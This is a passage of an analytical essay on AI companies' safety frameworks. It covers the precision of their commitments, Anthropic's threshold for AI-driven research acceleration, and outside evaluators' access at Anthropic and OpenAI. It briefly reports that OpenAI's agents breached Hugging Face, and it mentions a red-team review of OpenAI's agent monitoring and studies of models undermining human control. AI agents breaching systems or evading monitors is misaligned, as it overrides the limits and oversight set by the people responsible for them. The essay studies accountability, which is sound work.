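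Publishing a change log with reasons is less demanding, and Anthropic already does so, along with marked-up comparisons for most of its recent versions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening their texts without such explanations, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments. A log deters only changes that the company would be embarrassed to explain. It did not prevent Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company published with thousands of words of justification.

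Requiring outside consent would do the most to limit a company's power to rewrite its commitments. Anthropic could start by turning the trust's right to be consulted into a veto over any change that loosens a commitment. A body with no ties to the company would be more convincing, but it would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a useless test, and it might refuse to let the company drop one. A company facing such a body would also promise less. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few central promises, such as the one not to release a model whose risks the company cannot contain, if the company remains free to revise the testing methods that support them.

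## How exactly the promises say what must be done

Outsiders can notice that a company has loosened or broken a promise only if they can tell what the promise required. This is easier with a rule, such as a speed limit, than with a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving. Abbott and colleagues point out that standards have an advantage too, because a court can take the circumstances into account. But no court interprets an AI company's promise of "appropriate safeguards".

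A precise rule can also fail to constrain anyone. A speed limit of 55 does not slow drivers who normally go 50, and an exact threshold in a safety framework has no effect for years if no model will reach it in that time. Abbott and colleagues add that drafters can use precision to write exceptions and loopholes. A vague sign reading "drive slowly" works better than the limit of 55, but only because drivers roughly agree on what "slowly" means. AI developers have no comparable custom for "severe" risk or "adequate" protection.

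### The parts of an if-then commitment

Companies have mostly tried to make their safety frameworks as clear as rules by using if-then commitments. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example commitment concerns a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would allow many more people to make them. The commitment has five parts, and a company can be exact or vague about each.

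| Part | What the company has to settle | Karnofsky's worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which ability is dangerous | Advising a malicious person so well that they have a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Test | How to find out whether a model has the ability | Anything from long laboratory trials to quick sets of questions |
| Threshold | Which result triggers the promise | A result suggesting that the ability is near, to leave a safety margin |
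| Measure | What the company must then do | Release the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it |
| Deadline | When the measure must be in place | Before the company releases or even stores such a model, with a pause in development if necessary |

The test is the hardest part to get right. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and a search engine, then see who could produce a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can instead set similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use harmless materials, although these trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model, advising novices by text message, and then turn the conversations into quicker tests.

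In the simplest tests to run, a model answers questions about chemistry and biology. This is much easier than guiding somebody through the whole task, so a model that does badly is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. A company can therefore use such a test only to justify carrying on. Once its models do well, as Anthropic's did, the company needs a harder test or has to rely on judgment.

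Even a good test can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or look dangerous because it memorised similar problems during training. A company that names a test without saying how much effort its testers must make has therefore left much of its promise unspecified.

One vague part can make a whole commitment vague, even if the other parts are precise. Karnofsky found that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but let the company decide case by case which safeguards to match to which level. An outsider who learned that a model had reached a level might still not know what the company had to do. OpenAI's framework at that time tied the company's actions much more closely to a model's score. The company could release only models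 that scored "medium" or lower after it had applied its safeguards, so most of its discretion lay in how it scored them.

Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagreed about how soon dangerous abilities would arrive. People who expected these abilities soon would get safeguards, while people who thought they were far off would expect to pay for little more than testing. This compromise needs a clear threshold for when the safeguards are required. If the two camps cannot agree on whether a model has reached it, their original disagreement returns when far more money depends on the answer.

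### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic uses numbers to make its threshold for automated AI research more precise. A model can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, whose main condition is that progress has doubled in speed.

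Anthropic explains doubling with an example. In a hypothetical normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become 3 times as efficient, so its effective scale becomes 9 times as large. After two normal years, it is 81 times as large (9 × 9). A developer moving at double speed reaches that in one year, so its effective scale grows by a factor of 81 rather than 18.

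In general, a year at *s* times the normal speed multiplies effective scale by 9 to the power *s*. This formula can convert estimates of Anthropic's actual pace into the terms of its example. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

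| Speed of progress | Growth in effective scale in one year | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | Anthropic's hypothetical normal year |
| 1.5 | 27 times | Low end of METR's interval |
| 1.9 | 65 times | METR's central estimate |
| 2 | 81 times | Anthropic's threshold |
| 2.8 | 470 times | High end of METR's interval |

The middle column is only an illustration, because METR measured test scores and the 9 is Anthropic's invented baseline. It still shows how much the uncertainty matters, since the low and high ends of the interval give yearly growth figures that differ by a factor of about 17, and the threshold lies between them.

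The example also shows why Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Suppose AI helped researchers make two years' worth of improvements to their methods in one year, so that efficiency grew 9-fold instead of 3-fold. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, effective scale would grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal speed. To reach 81-fold, or twice the normal speed, the researchers would have to improve efficiency 27-fold in one year, which would normally take three.

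If Anthropic had chosen a looser threshold, such as doubled productivity, it would have found it very hard to deny having crossed it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing as an individual METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the average researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

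Even with the right quantity and an exact multiple, three large matters are left to judgment. One is the baseline. To cross Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In a hypothetical case, a developer's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index, once gained 13 a year for three generations, and now gain 22. That is more than double the normal pace but less than double the fast one. The result depends on whether AI's help during the fast period, several years ago, counts as significant. If it doesn't, the developer has not crossed the threshold. If it does, the fast period drops out of the comparison and the developer may have crossed it.

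Another is the cause. It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than, for example, extra staff or computing power. In its August risk report, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI was a key reason the faster pace had lasted. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). Most people would call 80% substantial, but the policy gives no figure, so Anthropic could also defend a stricter reading.

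Finally, the threshold depends on forecasts. It applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling, but only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Zinner compared versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that, in a November amendment, the company admitted it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Including expectations therefore makes sense, because a threshold based on observation alone would usually be met too late. But the policy does not limit how far ahead Anthropic may look or set a minimum level of confidence, so two honest forecasters could apply it to the same data and disagree.

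More access to the evidence does not remove the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of private data, much of which Anthropic later redacted. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that people at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic has defined the threshold very carefully, but the measurements are much less exact than the definition.

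### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and suggested an improvement for each.

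Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues call this the "peer ceiling", and they also calculated one for each area.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
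| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The scores measure more than precision, because a company also loses marks for leaving out a subject. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. But two of the findings are directly about precision.

The first concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, which it should state as a probability and a severity. A company might say that it will accept no more than a one in a million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. It could then choose thresholds and safeguards that keep the risk below that level. All twelve companies scored under 25% for defining a tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no tolerance still implies one through its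 choice of safeguards, but that outsiders cannot easily examine it or see when it rises.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept discretion over major decisions, including whether to pause development, by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The companies often left unclear who had the final say, and they tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for improving a company's own risk management than as ways for outsiders to hold it to account.

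The study has limits, several of which it acknowledges. It scored documents, so a careful company with a brief framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. It assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the promised measure was. Different scorers might also have given different marks. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was partly measuring how closely companies followed its own recommendations. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a framework provides 18% of the necessary safety. The comparisons between companies are more informative than the percentages, because the same people applied the same criteria to all twelve.

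The study is also a year old. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite its own. Anthropic would probably gain points on governance, because its current policy has more detail on reports and outside review, but lose points elsewhere, because the policy no longer lists the controls that future models will need.

### Exact procedures and loose outcomes

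Abbott and colleagues call a rule precise if it makes clear both the objective and the means of achieving it. A company can be precise about one and vague about the other. Anthropic's current policy contains many dates, intervals and head counts, nearly all of which concern procedure.

| Subject | What is exact | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | One every 3–6 months, covering the company's models as of a date at most 30 days before publication | How much risk would be too much |
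| Newly dangerous internal models | A published analysis within 30 days of determining that a model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed | How large a difference is "significant" |
| Access for staff | At least 200 employees see the unredacted report | What happens if they disagree with it |
| Outside reviewers, when the policy requires them | They receive the report within a week of its going to the board, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | What Anthropic must do if they object |
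| Compliance review | A third party carries it out about once a year | Whether the company's decisions were safe |

Some of the numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on Anthropic's own judgement. The 30 days for analysing a new internal model begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the company could take three months to reach that conclusion and still meet the deadline. Anthropic also decides which research the 14-day wait covers.

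The central phrase for outcomes is "strong argument", which appears in both Anthropic's recommendations to the industry and its promises that depend on rivals. Anthropic does not define "strong". It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed, and it concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

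A company can keep a promise to publish a risk report even if the report's argument is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had still kept its promise to publish a report. If it had also owed the public a strong argument, the policy would have provided no way to settle whether METR or Anthropic was right.

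Anthropic's older policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was no more exact about the final outcome. It promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no number for "acceptable". It was more exact about the intermediate steps, because it tied capability thresholds to required safeguards. Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models too rigid.

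An outcome can be stated precisely, as one of Anthropic's goals shows. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the system was supposed to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic said it would judge success by writing a report comparing the two sets of findings. The company says it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties it ran from April to September. The internal findings had to be "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves some room for argument. But the goal specifies a result, a method of comparison and a date, and it avoids the question of how safe is safe enough by comparing the system with another group of testers.

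This was only a Roadmap goal, however, so the company specified an outcome most exactly where its commitment to achieving it was weakest. This makes sense for a cautious drafter, because a number carries much less risk in a goal than in a promise. But a reader who counts the numbers in a framework will therefore overestimate how much the company has promised.

Precise procedures are still worth having. METR could criticise the February reasoning because Anthropic had published it, and employees who see the unredacted report can tell whether the public version misleads. Regular reporting cannot make a company act safely, but it does make the company write down its reasons while others still have time to object. How useful the procedure is depends on whether anyone competent reads the results and whether their criticism has consequences for the company.

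### How much vagueness the science excuses

The best argument for vague wording is that early attempts at detail went wrong. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between the models it was testing and the dangerous capability, and a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out its best performance. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances and that the science was not mature enough to set an exact buffer.

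Detail can also lock in the wrong safeguard. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stricter protection for any model able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level originally described, did not justify the ASL-3 standard. If the company had been unable to change the rule, it might have spent heavily on protection against a minor danger and had less left for serious ones.

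Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky's view carries weight because he did much to promote the earlier approach, but he is also defending a rewrite that he led.

SaferAI's figures suggest that immature science explains only part of the vagueness. If it were the main cause, companies should be much vaguer about how they measure risk, which is hard, than about who makes decisions. The peer ceilings fit this pattern, at 39% for analysis and 75% for governance. But the medians were 17% and 20%, so the typical company fell almost as far short of SaferAI's standard on governance as on analysis. Naming an executive responsible for risk needs no new science, yet the median company scored zero for it, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.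 The comparison is rough, because the criteria may be stricter in one area than in another, but a company does not seem to need any new discovery to say who has the power to stop a release.

A company that is unsure of the right number can also set a cautious one instead of leaving it out. If nobody knows whether the right buffer is three or ten, the company could choose ten until it knows more. It would sometimes be too careful, which is a real drawback. But without a number, it is likely to be least careful when a release is urgent, and outsiders will not be able to tell.

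Sharp thresholds are hard to apply when a measurement falls close to them. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, so close to the threshold of 2 that a small change in method could have changed the outcome. It makes little sense for a company to have no obligations at 1.97 and extensive ones at 2 when the measurement may be off by half. Anthropic's policy says only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards, which would be a partial remedy.

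A company can also specify what it will do when the evidence is unclear. If it promised to act as soon as it could no longer rule out that progress had doubled, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger the safeguards. If it promised to act only once it was confident of a doubling, the same interval would require nothing. The two promises use the same test and number, and differ only in who bears the risk of error. Anthropic's October 2024 policy leaned towards the more cautious version, since the company had to make a positive case that its models were far enough from a threshold. The current wording has elements of both, because an expected doubling is enough but Anthropic has to "determine" that it has met the conditions.

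A company can also combine rules and standards in one document. Abbott and colleagues describe how the drafters of Europe's original competition law did this. They banned price-fixing outright, because they could identify it in advance, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, because they could not foresee every abuse. A framework could do the same, with automatic consequences for a few results that everyone would find alarming and a "strong argument" requirement for the rest. The European drafters, however, could use a general ban because they had a court to interpret it.

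## Who interprets and checks the promises

Europe's general ban on agreements that distort competition constrains firms because a court decides what it covers. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what their promises cover, although in 2026 they began to show outsiders much more of their work. Delegation is easier to judge if we split it into five powers, because a company can delegate one and keep the other four.

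| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Decide what a clause means and whether it applies to a case | The company |
| Monitor | Examine models, records and staff to see what the company does | Mostly the company, with some outside evaluators on agreed terms |
| Publish | Tell the public what the monitoring found | The company, and some evaluators subject to redactions |
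| Set further rules | Add to the text or change it | The company, usually through its board |
| Stop a release | Hold a model back until somebody settles the dispute | The company |

Monitoring and publishing are separate powers, and Abbott and colleagues rank confidential monitoring below monitoring with publicity. An evaluator who can report only to the company is in effect a consultant. The company may learn a lot from the work, but nobody outside the company can react to it.

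### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes enough about its procedures for a reader to trace each power through the company, and most of them start with an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the July 2026 policy, the officer interprets the text, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports that somebody has broken the policy, so the employee who interprets and applies the rules also hears many of the complaints about how the company has applied them.

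Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism only after that.

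The exception is that both bodies must approve a report in which comparing Anthropic's risks with its rivals' played "a major role". This is the closest that anyone outside management comes to being able to stop a release, but the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played that role. Presumably the officer does, since the officer interprets the policy.

Anthropic set up the trust as part of its own governance, so the trust holds its powers outside management but not clearly outside the company. Still, the trust's approval is a stronger check than the officer's, because an employee who blocks the chief executive's plans is in a much weaker position than a trustee who does.

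Employees do some of the monitoring. They can report possible violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public.

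Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This gives up a little of the company's control over what is published, because employees who resign can raise concerns as outsiders who know how the company works. Ordinary confidentiality duties presumably still limit what they can reveal.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

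Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

The company alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. More parties can judge redactions, since the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The 200 or more employees who see the full version can also complain that the public one is too heavily redacted.

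Anthropic is not required to have a reviewer for a very powerful model if it publishes nearly everything about the model. This exemption is reasonable because any competent reader can then examine the argument. But a heavily redacted report is also exempt from mandatory review if Anthropic concludes that the model falls just short of the threshold. That exemption is much harder to defend, since the redactions may hide the evidence needed to check that conclusion.

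Something close to this happened in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought the true figure was probably lower, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had concluded that no model crossed the threshold, so the two conditions did not oblige it to show METR anything.

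The trust can now close this gap by requesting a review of all or part of any Risk Report. But the review may be private, in which case the trust gets an independent opinion that the public cannot see.

Anthropic proposes the reviewers, consults the board about them and needs the trust's approval. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose success depends "entirely" on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies, which doesn't explicitly rule out a team that depends mostly on such work. The rules on conflicts of interest are tighter. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone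 who works there.

Reviewers see far more of the report than the public does, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But since July, Anthropic has been able to divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise, so perhaps none of them will read the whole argument. The policy entitles them to the report but not to the records behind it, so they would have to take much of the evidence on trust, although Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions.

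Anthropic delegates the power to publish more fully than any other power. It asks reviewers for a public report on the quality of its reasoning, their disagreements with it and whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers cannot reveal confidential information, but otherwise they can write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

But their criticism may arrive too late to have much influence on the decision it is about, though it can still influence the next one. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. In an earlier case, METR published its review of one section of the February report on 8 May.

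About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. This gives an outsider some power to monitor the company, but only on procedure. The reviewer could object if a Risk Report was late, but not if it was on time and its argument was weak. The policy also doesn't promise that this review will be published.

Williams and Freund concluded in early 2026 that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". The trust later gained new powers, which weaken this criticism but do not fully answer it. Williams and Freund also suggested that a promise to work with outside review organisations would have encouraged them to develop, and Anthropic has since moved towards working with such organisations.

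### What outsiders can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic went well beyond its written policy. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

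These terms seem to have taken some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where careless publication could help an attacker. That risk justifies redactions, but not a power to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

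The July policy contains none of these arrangements, so Anthropic could end them without amending it. The arrangements are based on the company's September promise to admit evaluators, its agreements with those evaluators and, more loosely, the White House accord's provision for outside auditors.

OpenAI had given outsiders deep access earlier, but on stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehavior (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could examine the company's code, internal documents and details of the monitors' configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

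The two visitors worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards and that it had patched every vulnerability affecting safeguards in production. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

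Of the five powers, OpenAI shared much of the power to monitor and very little of the power to publish. That may be acceptable in a security exercise, where the main aim is to find and fix vulnerabilities, but it is much less useful to outsiders who want to know whether the company keeps its promises.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to admit evaluators with "employee-like access". The company announced its first four on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a different task:

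- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of its team as six people, who will work inside the company for four months.
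- Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. A longer one may follow in 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The contracts differ in what they let each evaluator say publicly. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

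| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Code, documents, monitor settings and about a dozen staff | A broad summary, without the right to disclose redactions |
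| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with an account of how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Its findings, except those on internal-only models |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that evaluators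 can ask to speak to other employees.

OpenAI's reply is partly fair, because the company admitted these groups voluntarily and a pilot can reasonably start small. But "employee-like" is fairly easy to interpret, and employees can usually approach each other about work without permission.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators study models and the tools for monitoring them. They may uncover a broken commitment, but they have no general assignment to look for one.

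Most other companies have delegated less to outsiders, at least on paper. Some only intend to explore outside oversight, and xAI just lists what it "may" show outside teams.

### What makes a reviewer independent

METR does well on the usual test of independence, which is funding. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies (free use of their models) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew its free tokens, METR's work would become more expensive, but its existence would not be threatened.

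Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's researchers are its main audience.

The company's control over access may matter more than money. Even a nonprofit with its own funds can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in, and the developer can decline to invite it again. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot with several companies. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with them and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered participants a "silent exit option", apparently a way to drop out without publicity. It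 also set a high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer would often omit a poorly supported claim anyway. But the omissions all favor the companies, so METR's criticisms deserve somewhat more weight than the absence of criticism.

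Letting companies choose their evaluators creates a similar pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose theirs, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the team and chooses which staff the evaluators may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's account. A company that picks among several evaluators can put pressure on all of them without corrupting any, because the others will notice if it stops inviting those who cause trouble.

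Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, and Anthropic excludes evaluators that hold its shares. Its trust must also approve the reviewers its policy requires. A stronger arrangement would let the trust, or a body serving several companies, choose from a list that the company could not edit. The company would still need to be able to object to real conflicts of interest, such as a reviewer about to join a rival.

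Outside investigators also need enough time to use the access they are given. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident inside OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

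Employees can make up for some of these limits by telling evaluators where to look, if they feel safe doing so. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

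Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs a rule that lets it discipline anyone who mishandles secrets, but it could also use that rule against a researcher who was too helpful to an evaluator. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

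The terms of the November pilots increase this concern. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. All three researchers have criticised the new arrangement. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having such conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment. He recalled that nobody had a good answer. Balesni is a party to the dispute, but the pledge and the contract terms are public, so readers can compare them without relying on his account.

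### Governments as testers

A government body avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on AI companies for income or survival, though it may still depend on them for access to their models. Under agreements signed in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the US AI Safety Institute examine major models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The governments gained some power to monitor models and publish results, but neither institute could order a company to delay a release.

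The pre-release scrutiny that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary, so a developer can keep the power to stop a release even when officials examine its model first. The pressure such a test creates depends heavily on publicity. A company has a reason to cooperate if people can find out that it refused the test or released a model despite a bad result. The public has to trust both the company and the officials if the results stay between them.

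Private evaluators also have ties to governments. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's donors and partners, and METR earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. These ties make METR less dependent on the companies, but they would also make it a poor choice to evaluate either body.

Anthropic has proposed letting outsiders stop a release. The US Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The evaluator, the department and the judge would not profit from the release. However, the proposal would require a statute, and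 Mowshowitz considers the terms of the draft bill unacceptable.

### Vague rules and their interpreters

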